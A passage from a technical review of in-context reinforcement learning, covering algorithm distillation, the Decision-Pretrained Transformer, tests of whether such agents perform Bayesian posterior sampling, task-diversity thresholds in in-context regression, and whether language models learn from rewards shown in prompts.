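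| Dark Room (Hard) | the goal square on a 17×17 grid | 1, once per episode | A3C |
| Dark Key-to-Door | the squares of an invisible key and an invisible door | 1 for the key, then 1 for the door | A3C |
| Watermaze | a hidden platform in a 3D room seen through a camera | 1 for reaching it | DQN |

UCB is a hand-written bandit rule that adds a bonus to the estimated payout of arms it has rarely tried. A3C and DQN are standard algorithms that train neural networks by reinforcement learning. In these experiments, A3C pooled the experience of 100 copies of the agent, and DQN pooled that of 16.

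In Dark Room, the agent sees only its own coordinates. Every episode lasts 20 steps and begins in the centre, so the agent can visit at most 20 of the other 80 squares per episode and needs at least four episodes to check them all. A good agent remembers where it has looked, and once it finds the goal, it goes straight there in later episodes.

The distilled transformer improved with experience on every task. On the dark tasks, its final performance matched that of an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13%. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible key and door combinations in Dark Key-to-Door appeared in training, yet the transformer did nearly as well as possible on mostly unseen ones. Memory across episodes was essential. Learning first appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes.

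To test whether the learning histories mattered, Laskin and colleagues trained a second transformer with the same architecture, context length and loss, but only on data from agents that had already mastered their tasks. They call this expert distillation. This learner intervention changes only the outer loop's data. The expert-distilled transformer's performance stayed flat or got worse in Dark Room, its harder version and Watermaze. It improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, because each episode of that task starts the agent on a random square, which was sometimes near the key.

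One explanation is that an expert in Dark Room walks directly to the goal, so a transformer trained on experts has no examples of what to do when the goal is unknown. If that were the only problem, showing it a record of someone else's search might help. Laskin and colleagues tried something similar, filling the contexts of both transformers with the same recorded play from different stages of the source's training. The expert-distilled transformer improved slightly, then stayed at about the level of the recorded play. The transformer trained on learning histories kept improving to near-optimal play, and got there faster when the recorded play was better.

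Both transformers began this test with the same evidence, so it comes closer to isolating what training stored in their weights. The expert-distilled transformer had learned to continue the play in its context, and the one trained on learning histories had also learned to improve on it.

The transformer needed far less experience on a new task than the source algorithm it was trained to imitate (A3C or DQN), though the source algorithm's final performance was slightly higher. Much of this gain comes from how Laskin and colleagues recorded the training data. A3C's 100 copies shared what they learned, but each copy's history was saved separately. Each history therefore shows the full improvement in a hundredth of the total experience, and a transformer that imitates it has to improve just as much from a single stream. They also got a faster learner by training on data from an A3C agent with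 only one copy and keeping every tenth episode, which shortened each history from 2,000 episodes to 200.

Shortening the records can't add evidence about where the goal is, so the transformer must need less evidence than the source did. This is probably because the source starts every task with a random network and has to learn how to move around the grid as well as where to go. The transformer has seen about 2,000 histories in which the grid worked the same way and the goal stayed put, so on a new task it only has to find the goal. Its weights already contain what the tasks have in common, so it learns faster than the source but doesn't reach a higher final score.

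The bandit experiment tested what happens when this shared knowledge is misleading. The odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in training, while the even-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in the test. All three methods were trained on the same task distribution, but only algorithm distillation could learn the reversed bandits, doing nearly as well as UCB. RL² learned well on ordinary bandits but failed on the reversed ones. Expert distillation did poorly on both, though better than chance on the ordinary ones.

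The difference between RL² and algorithm distillation makes sense given their losses. RL² trains for reward, and favouring odd arms earned more reward in training. Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to predict UCB's choices. Those choices depend on past payouts and how many times each arm has been tried, not on whether the arm's number is odd or even, so the transformer gains nothing by favouring odd arms. The two outer loops therefore store different information in the weights, even though the tasks came from the same distribution.

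*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) argues that memorised training tasks can't explain success on the reversed bandits, and that some reinforcement learning process must be running inside the network. The success is evidence against the simplest version of the weights answer, in which the agent just picks the most similar training task. But it isn't conclusive, because on a natural reading of the set-up, about one training bandit in twenty already favoured the even arms, so the test made a rare kind of task common.

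### Do these agents perform Bayesian inference?

None of the three recipes requires the network to calculate probabilities over tasks. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network with memory can end up behaving as if it did. In the two mirror-image bandits, one reward from the left arm raises the posterior that left is the good arm to 3/4. Of all the training runs in which the first pull of the left arm was rewarded, three quarters come from the left-favouring world. A network that learns the average of what happens next in these runs will therefore predict as if it had calculated that posterior. The runs already occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, so the network only has to fit the results. Ortega and colleagues describe this as turning a hard inference problem into a regression problem.

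The agent's memory needs to hold only a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the history about the task. In a bandit task with independent arms that either give a reward or don't, the number of wins and losses on each arm is enough, regardless of their order.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this account by comparing trained agents with ideal Bayesian ones on prediction and bandit tasks. The two behaved alike. Each could approximately simulate the other, which suggests that they keep track of similar information. The paper also showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of meta-learning, so an agent that becomes Bayes-optimal will remain so under further training.

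For DPT, the connection with Bayesian inference follows from the loss. A model that minimises $L_{\text{DPT}}$ exactly must output the true probability that each action is the best one, given the record:

$$P(a^* = a \mid s, D) = \sum_T p(T \mid D)\; \pi^*_T(a \mid s)$$

Here $p(T \mid D)$ is the posterior probability of task $T$, and $\pi^*_T$ is the best policy for that task. Drawing an action from this distribution is the same as drawing a task from the posterior and then following the best policy for it. This is posterior sampling, known in bandit problems as Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling under certain conditions.

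This explains how DPT can explore without being trained to explore. In the mirror-image bandits, after one reward from the left arm, a Thompson sampler still pulls the right arm a quarter of the time. An ideal RL² agent would start from the same posterior but choose whatever earns the most over the rest of the trial, so on the last pull it would always take the arm that looks better.

Lee and colleagues tested DPT on five-armed bandits with noisy rewards. Given fixed records like those in training, it chose arms about as well as Thompson sampling and clearly better than a rule that picks the arm with the highest average so far. When DPT gathered its own experience, it explored about as efficiently as the standard hand-written rules. They also trained it on bandits whose arms were linked by a hidden linear structure, using records from an algorithm that ignored the structure. DPT still performed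 like an efficient algorithm designed to use that structure. The structure must therefore have entered the weights through the labels and the variety of training tasks.

If the Bayesian account is correct, the weights supply a prior over tasks and the likelihoods, meaning how probable each observation would be in each task. The feedback supplies the observations.

The reversed bandits fit this account less well. If even-numbered arms were better in 5% of the training bandits, the prior odds against them were 19 to 1. In the mirror-image bandits, each reward from an arm triples the odds in its favour, so three rewards would overcome those odds. Ten arms make the problem harder, but with 100 pulls an ideal Bayesian agent should start badly and then recover. RL² didn't recover, which suggests it was approximately Bayesian only where training had given it plenty of examples.

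### A direct test of the Bayesian account

Agents can match Thompson sampling's rewards without choosing actions the way a Thompson sampler does. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the probabilities that trained models assign to their actions, and derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet.

The first is that the action probabilities should depend on the record only through its sufficient statistic. If we shuffle the record of a bandit without changing which reward goes with which pull, the probabilities should stay the same. They should also stay the same if we change individual rewards but keep each arm's number of pulls and total payout, provided the reward noise is normally distributed.

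The second condition is the martingale property. Suppose we sample possible continuations of the task from the model's own predictions of actions and rewards. The model's action probabilities will change along each continuation, but their average over all continuations should equal its present probabilities. Otherwise, the average change would be predictable in advance, and a Bayesian agent would already have included it in its present probabilities.

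The mirror-image bandits can illustrate this. Suppose the posterior that left is the good arm is 3/4. The chance that the next pull of the left arm pays is then 5/8. A payout would raise the posterior to 9/10, and a failure would lower it to 1/2. The average is

$$\tfrac{5}{8}\times\tfrac{9}{10} + \tfrac{3}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

Chen and colleagues tested the first condition on DPT in three kinds of bandit. Each test used 5,000 sampled bandits and records of 25 to 500 pulls. In one version, they sorted each record from lowest to highest reward. In another, they replaced an arm's rewards with values close to their average. DPT's action probabilities shifted systematically in every test, and the largest p-value was about 0.0002.

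DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate future rewards. To test the martingale property, Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in the record, much as algorithm distillation does with actions. Both variants also failed the first condition. DPT′ violated the martingale property in every test, and GDPT violated it in all but two. In bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT nevertheless earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling.

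The transformer's sensitivity to order wasn't the main cause. Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the record could not affect the output. This guaranteed that the models passed the sorting test, but they still failed when the individual rewards changed, and DPT′ still violated the martingale property.

This evidence against the Bayesian account is limited in several ways. The p-values show that the deviations are real, but with 5,000 samples even a small deviation can produce a tiny p-value. Sorting a record by reward also produces a history unlike most of those in the transformer's training data, and a network can be close to Bayesian on ordinary histories without handling unusual ones correctly. Lee and colleagues' proof concerns an idealised model, so imperfect trained models don't refute it. Chen and colleagues tested only bandits and DPT-style models, while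 Mikulik and colleagues studied other agents.

We can still say that these agents behave roughly like Bayesian ones on familiar tasks, but the stronger claim that they carry out posterior sampling fails for the models that Chen and colleagues tested. This also affects how far we can read the weights as a prior plus a set of likelihoods. In these bandits, the order of the rewards contains no information about the arms, so if changing the order changes what the agent does, the effect comes from the weights, not the evidence.

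### Copies of a learning process

Transformers can acquire in-context learning from data that contains no learning, although the name "algorithm distillation" suggests that they extract a learning algorithm from their training data. Zisman and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* by training transformers on artificial histories. They produced the histories by adding noise to a policy and gradually reducing it, so that play improved over each history without any algorithm learning from the rewards.

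The rewards in these histories don't cause the improvement, since play would get better on the same schedule whatever the rewards were. But they help a transformer work out which task it is in, which helps it predict the later, less noisy actions. This may be enough to produce an agent that responds to rewards. If so, the expert-distilled transformer failed because its data didn't show gradual progress from poor play to good, and it doesn't matter much whether real learning produced that progress.

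A transformer trained on histories from a real algorithm also copies the algorithm's faults. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, point out that reinforcement learning algorithms usually change their policies in small steps, sometimes deliberately. After discovering something useful, such an algorithm may repeat its old mistakes for many episodes before the discovery fully takes effect. A transformer trained to predict the algorithm's actions will learn to repeat those mistakes too, even though it isn't limited to small policy changes and could act on the discovery at once.

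Their remedy, DICP, trains the same transformer to predict what each action will lead to as well as which action the source took. With $L_{\text{Im}}$ for the imitation loss and $L_{\text{Dyn}}$ for the error in predicting rewards, observations and future returns, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{Im}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{Dyn}}(\theta)$$

On a new task, the agent proposes several actions, simulates their consequences and takes the one with the highest predicted return. The source's slowness affects which actions appear in the record but not what those actions lead to, so it needn't carry over to the agent's predictions of consequences.

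Son and colleagues tested this on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The table shows success rates for the In-Context Decision Transformer, a relative of algorithm distillation that predicts high-level decisions, each guiding several actions. They trained it on histories from two source algorithms, PPO and SAC.

| Source and method | Reach | Push | Pick-Place | Sweep | Peg-Insert |
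|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no planning | 100% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 76% |
| PPO, with planning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| SAC, no planning | 85% | 65% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| SAC, with planning | 85% | 69% | 20% | 3% | 3% |

Planning helped on most tasks, but the choice of source algorithm mattered far more. Son and colleagues hadn't tuned SAC for these tasks, so the table is weak evidence about which source algorithm is better in general. It does show how much a distilled agent depends on the learning histories it was trained on, and that planning couldn't make up for the poor SAC histories. With plain algorithm distillation and PPO, the gains from planning were smaller, and success fell slightly on Reach (from 86% to 84%) and Push (from 88% to 87%).

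When the transformer was trained to predict consequences but acted without planning, it did about as well as a transformer that had never learned to predict them. The knowledge in the weights improved the agent's behaviour only when the procedure for choosing actions used it. Changing that procedure therefore affects how skilled the agent appears, even though the weights and the feedback stay the same.

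In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) extended algorithm distillation to simulated robots. They had a similar worry about inherited faults, suspecting that a distilled agent might reproduce the sudden drops in performance that some of the fastest source algorithms showed during training. They chose the source for each task partly for its stability. They also found that learning could improve with contexts much longer than the two to four episodes that were enough in the dark tasks.

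### What happens inside the network

Training a transformer to copy an algorithm or predict the best action doesn't determine how it does so. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) looked inside a small DPT-style transformer trained on 5×5 grids and branching mazes. In every new environment, the agent sees each location as an unfamiliar list of ten numbers, so it can't recognise places from training. It has to use a record collected by an exploring policy to find its way from a given starting point to the reward.

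Fang and Rajan gave Q-learning the same records as the transformer. Q-learning is a standard hand-written algorithm that estimates how valuable each action is in each state. On the grids, the transformer performed close to its best once the record contained a single reward, while Q-learning did much worse. The transformer also took shortcuts through places that didn't appear in the record.

In the branching mazes, the transformer's advantage over tabular Q-learning depended on where the agent started. Q-learning did about as well from places the exploring policy had visited before it found a reward, but worse from places visited only after the last reward. Q-learning passes value backwards along recorded moves, so a path that leads away from the goal doesn't help it get back. The transformer had learned in training that moves can be reversed, so it could follow such a path in the other direction.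 Its trained weights therefore helped much more from the later places than from the earlier ones, although both learners had the same record.

Fang and Rajan then looked for signs of the two standard approaches to reinforcement learning. An agent that relies on values should carry an estimate of how good each location is. On the grids, they found what looked like such an estimate, but it tracked straight-line distance to the goal more closely than the true number of moves. In the branching mazes, they found a usable estimate only within two or three steps of the reward. An agent that plans a path should consult its memory of the places between itself and the goal, but the transformer still chose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked its access to those memories as it decided.

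They propose that the transformer uses a different method for each kind of environment. On the grids, it arranges the places in the record into a map, calculates the angle from its position to the goal and moves in that direction. In the mazes, it marks the remembered moves that lie on the route from the entrance to the reward. It follows the marks if it is on that route, and otherwise moves back towards the entrance. This default is correct in all but 6 of the 127 places in the test maze. The transformer does much of this computation while it processes the record, and stores the results alongside the memories.

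Trained networks can also implement textbook algorithms. Wang, Chandra and Zhang studied a simplified transformer trained to predict future rewards, without choosing any actions. They proved that one of the weight settings with the lowest possible training loss makes every layer perform one step of temporal difference learning, a standard rule that moves the prediction for a state towards the next reward plus the prediction for the following state. The weights can therefore hold either a general learning rule or methods that work only because the training environments were grids or mazes, and it may not be possible to tell which from an agent's rewards on familiar tasks.

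### Erasing the context

Suppose a distilled agent in Dark Room has found the goal and now walks to it in every episode. If we clear its context and put it back in the centre of the same room, its first move will have the same probabilities as on its first visit, and it will have to search again.

When its context is cleared, the distilled agent loses the location of the goal, one of 81 squares. A network like Fang and Rajan's also loses the map and the marked route, although it can rebuild them if it gets the record back. The weights keep everything the training tasks had in common, such as how moves change the agent's position and how to search for a goal.

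The context can also lose old material without anyone clearing it. In Laskin and colleagues' experiments, the context holds only a fixed number of recent steps, so the episode in which the agent first found the goal eventually drops out. The agent can still find the goal as long as it keeps returning there, because each visit adds a new record of the goal's location.

Running an agent with an empty context is one way to see what its weights contribute on their own. Chen and colleagues interpret the action probabilities at that point as the model's prior. These probabilities show what the agent prefers before it has any evidence, but not how it will respond to evidence. For example, a bandit agent trained on arms that are equally likely to be good should have no initial preference, and an untrained network might have none either. Their action probabilities would look the same until the first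 reward arrived.

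## When does outer training produce a general learner?

Two different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour on the training tasks. One stores a solution to each task, and feedback only determines which to use, while the other encodes a procedure for working out a solution from the feedback. On a task that was not in training, a learner with only stored solutions can do no better than the closest one or a blend of several, but a learner with a procedure can arrive at a solution that no training task had.

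Where the capability comes from depends on whether the weights store solutions or a procedure for finding them. If they store solutions, outer training has already found the one the task needs, as the weights answer holds. If they store a procedure, a task label cannot replace the feedback, because the weights hold no ready-made solution for it to pick out. The feedback then supplies the content of the solution, and the weights supply the method of extracting it, which is closer to the interaction answer. Moeini and colleagues also report a hypothesis of this second kind, that agents generalise because the network's computation implements a reinforcement learning algorithm.

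Success on familiar tasks can't show whether outer training has produced a general learner, because a model that had only stored its training tasks could also succeed on them. In linear regression, we know exactly how such a model would behave, which helps us tell the two apart.

### Counting the training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on tasks that each consist of $D$ hidden numbers, the vector $w$. An example from the task is an input $x$ of $D$ random numbers and a target

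$$y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. In the main experiments $D$ was 8 and $\sigma^2$ was 0.25. The transformer reads up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each target from the examples before it. These examples are its feedback, and its weights stay fixed while it reads them.

Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ vectors from a normal distribution, each defining a task, and trained the transformer only on those tasks. Every training sequence had new inputs and new noise, so only the tasks repeated. They varied $M$ while keeping the total number of training sequences at 128 million. Then they tested the transformer on the $M$ training tasks and on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

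Each test has a best possible estimator. For the old tasks it is

$$\hat{w}_{\text{store}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

This estimator compares every stored vector with the examples and averages them, giving far more weight to the ones that fit. It is Bayesian inference with the $M$ training tasks as the prior. (Raventós and colleagues call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error.) For new tasks the best estimator is ridge regression:

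$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \big(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs so far, and $y$ lists their targets. Ridge regression fits a line through the examples and pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few of them. It is also Bayesian, but its prior is the whole normal distribution, so it needs no list of tasks.

An example with one hidden number shows how the two differ. Suppose the store contains $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, and the new task has $w = 2$. The first example is $x = 1$, $y = 2$. The stored value 1 fits much better than $-1$, so the store's estimate is almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives $2/1.25 = 1.6$. After four such examples, ridge regression gives 1.88 and the store still gives 1. Because the weights $p_i$ are positive and add up to 1, the store's estimate always stays within the range of the stored values, no matter how much feedback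 there is.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the store, performing close to optimally on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the store would have.

To see whether this was a real change of method, Raventós and colleagues trained the transformer on more sequences from the same tasks, which should make memorising easier. Up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training pushed the transformer away from ridge regression. Above the threshold, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression and made it better at new tasks. They found the same threshold whether they increased the number of sequences per training step or the number of steps.

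They also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training vectors. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did as badly on these tasks as the store, and one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

### Missing the training optimum

The training loss covers only the $M$ old tasks, and the store is the estimator that minimises it. A transformer that fully minimised this loss would therefore be a store and would fail on new tasks. Even with 32,768 training tasks, the store is clearly worse than ridge regression on new vectors, so the transformer can't succeed there by closely matching the training optimum. It solves new tasks because it falls short of that optimum in a way that helps it generalise. This also complicates the Bayesian account of trained agents in the previous section, since an ideal Bayesian learner whose prior was the actual list of training tasks would do worse on new tasks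 than the transformer does.

Raventós and colleagues used a smaller transformer, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, to check whether the original simply hadn't trained long enough to memorise so many tasks. With few tasks, the smaller transformer first approached ridge regression and later turned back towards the store of memorised tasks. The training time before this turn grew roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks. Near the threshold this pattern broke, and the transformer kept approaching ridge regression to the end of the run, even when they trained it four times as long. A still longer run could in principle produce the turn, but the break in the pattern makes that less likely.

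Another possibility is that the transformer stored the tasks imprecisely and the imprecision happened to help. To test this, they built a store that replaced each stored vector with a small cloud of possible vectors, and chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this store.

If the loss doesn't favour ridge regression, something else in the outer loop must. Raventós and colleagues suggest implicit regularisation, a tendency of training to settle on simpler solutions even when the loss doesn't reward them. An explicit penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, although it also made the predictions worse. Adding layers or width to the small transformer raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can store more tasks. The general procedure therefore depends partly on the architecture and the training method, as well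 as on the tasks.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) derived a similar transition mathematically for a much simpler learner in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. Linear attention is a simplified transformer layer. Their version adds up the products $y_i x_i$ over the examples and multiplies the sum by a single trained matrix (plus a small correction). With $k$ training tasks in $d$ dimensions, and in the limit of long contexts and plentiful training data, the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks shrinks in proportion to $1 - k/d$ and vanishes once $k$ exceeds $d$. A learner that only stored its training tasks would need a number of them exponential in $d$ to do well on new ones.

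Raventós and colleagues' threshold also grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32. But that is around 2,000 tasks per dimension, compared with one in Lu and colleagues' model, probably because a single matrix can't store many tasks and so has to generalise with far fewer of them.

The change may also involve more than two stages. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes four algorithmic phases and identifies a "task recognition head", a component that helps form an internal summary of the current task. It also treats such summaries as an alternative mechanism for generalising, so finding a component that recognises tasks doesn't prove that a network contains only a store.

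### How much of the task space training covers

Raventós and colleagues drew their training tasks and new tasks from the same distribution, so the new tasks were unseen but of the same kind. A harder test is to exclude a whole region of the task space from training and then evaluate the model on tasks from that region.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, ran this test with ten-dimensional regression. All task vectors had length 1, so the vectors lay on the surface of a sphere. The researchers picked one vector as the pole and trained 12 transformers, each only on vectors within a set angle of it, from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere). Every sequence used a newly drawn vector, so the number of tasks was effectively unlimited and only the coverage varied. They then tested each transformer at different distances from the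 pole.

Transformers trained on a region smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside their region and worse outside it. Those trained on larger regions did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy targets, the threshold rose to about 135°. The Bayes-optimal estimator for the training tasks gives zero probability to every vector outside the region, so at best it can pick the nearest vector inside. As in the earlier experiment, the transformers generalised by departing from that optimum.

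The angles make the achievement sound larger than it is. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a region extending 120° from the pole already covers about 94% of the surface, and one extending 135° covers more than 99%. The transformers still extrapolate a fair distance, because the opposite pole is 60° from the nearest training task when the region ends at 120°. Some generalisation outside the region appeared once it extended about 45° from the pole, where training covered less than 1% of the sphere.

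Goddard and colleagues then varied coverage and the number of tasks together, using 480 models. Models trained on few tasks fitted those tasks and failed on all others. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region could solve new tasks only within that region. Solving tasks across the whole sphere required both enough training tasks and enough coverage. The distinction between a store and a procedure is therefore too simple for the models trained on many tasks from a narrow region, because their weights contain a procedure that works only there.

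A local procedure can be useful when examples are scarce. With only a few, transformers trained on a narrow region made smaller errors there than ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the pull towards zero. Their weights already contained more of the answer, so they needed less feedback. With many examples, the transformer trained on the narrowest region did worse than least squares even within that region.

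The direction in which tasks vary matters as well. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the linear attention model to training and test tasks that vary by different amounts in different directions. Write $C_{\text{test}}$ for the matrix that records how much the test tasks vary in each direction. The error on new tasks then has two parts:

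$$E = E_0 + \tfrac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,K\big)$$

The first part doesn't depend on how the directions align. The matrix $K$ comes from the training tasks and is largest in directions where those tasks varied least, so a learner makes its biggest errors on test tasks that vary mainly in those directions. In this model, adding training tasks lowers the error when the training and test directions align well, but can raise it when they align badly.

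Letey and colleagues checked the second term against a small nonlinear transformer. Its rank correlation with the transformer's actual error was 0.99, although two simpler measures reached 0.98 and 0.96. They also found that when training tasks are scarce, a learner can do better if it trains on tasks concentrated in the few strongest directions rather than on the test distribution. This helps because it learns those directions well instead of learning all of them poorly, but the advantage shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

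### The same tasks with a different learner

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two architectures trained on the same tasks. In each task, the target is a function of how far the input points in a hidden direction. The function is the same for every task, and the learner has to find the direction from the examples.

Both architectures use one layer of linear attention. The kernel learner expands each input of 32 numbers into 559 fixed nonlinear features and applies attention to those. The feature learner applies attention to the original 32 numbers and passes the result through a curve learned in training. The kernel learner's attention matrix has 312,481 entries, and the feature learner's has 1,024. Gu and colleagues trained both on the same pool of 24 tasks, with 1,024 examples in each context. A model that always answered zero would have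 an error of about 1.

| Training sequences | Learner | Error on the 24 training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With about 33 times as much training data, the kernel learner more than halved its error on the old tasks and outperformed the feature learner on them. Its error on new tasks barely changed, and the theory predicts that it would stay near 0.67 even with unlimited data. These results come from single training runs, but they closely match the theoretical predictions. When Gu and colleagues increased the number of tasks in their calculations, the kernel learner lost its advantage on the old ones.

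This is a learner intervention, since both architectures received the same training sequences and the same examples at test time. The position of the learner's nonlinear step affected what it could extract from a context and how much feedback it could use. After ample training on many tasks, a longer context at test time always helps the kernel learner but can harm the feature learner, whose final curve is fitted to the context length used in training.

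The number of tasks needed to make a learner general depends on the dimension of the tasks, how widely they are spread and how much the network can memorise, and none of these studies gives a universal number.

### From regression to reinforcement learning

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) found a similar change outside linear regression. It trained transformers, with as little built-in structure as possible, to learn from whole datasets in their context. The aim was a transformer that could learn from datasets significantly different from those used in training. As the number of tasks or the size of the model grew, the transformers transitioned between memorisation, task identification (which corresponds to selecting from a store) and general learning-to-learn.

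The evidence is less direct in reinforcement learning because nobody can write down the estimator that a pure store would use for a task like opening a door with a robot. Researchers instead rely mostly on success and failure on held-out tasks. Results are good in small environments. For example, Laskin and colleagues' distilled agent handled mostly unseen combinations of key and door, although the grid never changed.

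AdA, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), was an early attempt to train on a much greater variety of tasks. The researchers tested AdA and human players on 30 hand-written tasks that were kept out of AdA's training. Both AdA and the humans improved over repeated trials. On most tasks, AdA's score rose at least as steeply as the human scores, especially in the first few trials. Improvement over trials is better evidence of a learning procedure than a high score on the first attempt, which could come from the weights alone. But AdA did not improve this way on some tasks, and an agent may improve on a held-out task by combining behaviours it already has.

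The limits are clearer in an agent trained on far fewer tasks. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 87 simulated control tasks from four collections, ranging from walking bodies to robot hands and industrial machinery. They produced the training histories by noise distillation, which they adapted to continuous actions by blending each of an expert's actions with random noise:

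$$a_t = (1 - \epsilon_t)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(s_t) + \epsilon_t u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is a random action and $\epsilon_t$ falls from 1 to 0 over the history. The agent received no task label. Polubarov and colleagues also rescaled the observations and rewards so that raw values would reveal less about the task, which forced the agent to rely more on its context. They then tested the agent with an empty context.

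| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Training tasks | Improves over episodes to near the expert's level |
| Walking bodies with gravity changed by 10%, or with a thicker medium | Near the expert's level, but takes more episodes |
| Industrial settings outside the training range | Near the expert's level, slightly lower at the end |
| New task: unlock a door | 47% of the expert's score |
| New task: open a door inward | Steady at 31% of the expert's score |
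| New task: pick an object from a bin | No better than random actions |
| New task: lift a kettle with robot hands | Worse than random actions |

The last four rows show one success and one failure from each of two collections. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that Vintix can't yet handle significantly new tasks. Even the successes are mixed evidence of learning, because a score that stays at 31% shows that something in the weights transfers to the new task, but not that the agent improves by using its rewards.

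The regression experiments would lead us to expect roughly this result from too few tasks. The training data contained 222.7 million steps, or about 2.6 million per task, but in regression, extra data from a short list of tasks strengthened the store without improving performance on new tasks. Polubarov and colleagues also point to the number of tasks, noting that earlier work used much larger sets even for toy problems. They didn't vary the number, though, so the comparison with regression is only an analogy. Architecture may also have contributed, because Vintix has separate input and output layers for each type of body or machine. Its successor, *Vintix II* (2026), builds on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer instead of algorithm distillation.

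Held-out tasks also test only one kind of generality. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that an agent may do well on new tasks and still fail when a task changes partway through, because its context then contains evidence from before the change. Ridge regression has this weakness because it has no way to decide which feedback to ignore. If the hidden number is 1 for eight examples and $-1$ for the next eight, all with $x = 1$, its estimate after sixteen examples is 0, which is wrong for both.

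If the main problem is a shortage of tasks, one remedy is to generate them at random. Duan and colleagues did this on a small scale with their ten-state environments, and *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL as doing it on a very large scale. OmniRL generates decision problems with random rewards and random rules for how actions change the state, and trains a transformer to model histories of many different policies acting in them. Memorising individual problems helps little when the next one has different rules, so this training should favour learning a procedure instead.

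Training only on random rules may make an agent slower to learn problems that do have structure. Fang and Rajan's transformer beat Q-learning in mazes partly because it had learned in training that moves can be reversed. An agent trained only on random rules would have to discover this from feedback. OmniRL is also restricted to discrete states and actions, according to *ICR-RL*, which presents a competing method, so even a very general procedure for such problems wouldn't carry over directly to a robot arm.

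*ICR-RL* removes reinforcement learning from the outer loop. It turns a decision problem into regression problems and gives them to TabPFN, a regression model that learns from examples in its context and was pretrained without any decision problems or records of agents acting in them. The weights contain a general procedure for regression, and the agent's experience supplies the examples. But people designed the step that turns choosing actions into regression, so part of the learning procedure is in neither the meta-trained weights nor the feedback.

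## Do language models learn from rewards shown in the prompt?

RL², algorithm distillation and DPT all train a network to learn from the experience in its context. Nobody designed an ordinary language model's training for that purpose, but people often ask such a model to do the same thing. They give it a task, score its answer, put the answer and the score into the next prompt, and ask it to try again. The weights stay frozen throughout. If $q$ is the task, $\tau_i$ is attempt number $i$ and $r_i$ is its score, the model draws its next attempt from

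$$\tau_t \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid q,\ \tau_1, r_1,\ \ldots,\ \tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1}\big)$$

A reward shown in the prompt is only a number in the text, so an experimenter can change it directly while keeping the weights, the task and the earlier attempts the same. If the model improves by learning from its rewards, false rewards should reduce the improvement. If it improves just as much with false rewards, the improvement must come from the weights or from something else in the prompt.

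Researchers had already tried this with labelled examples. In 2022 Min and colleagues put examples with random labels into the prompt and found that accuracy on new examples fell only a little. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs and answers look like. In 2023 Wei and colleagues flipped the labels and found that large models tended to follow the flipped labels, while small ones mostly kept giving the answers they had learned in training. Rewards might also affect some models more than others.

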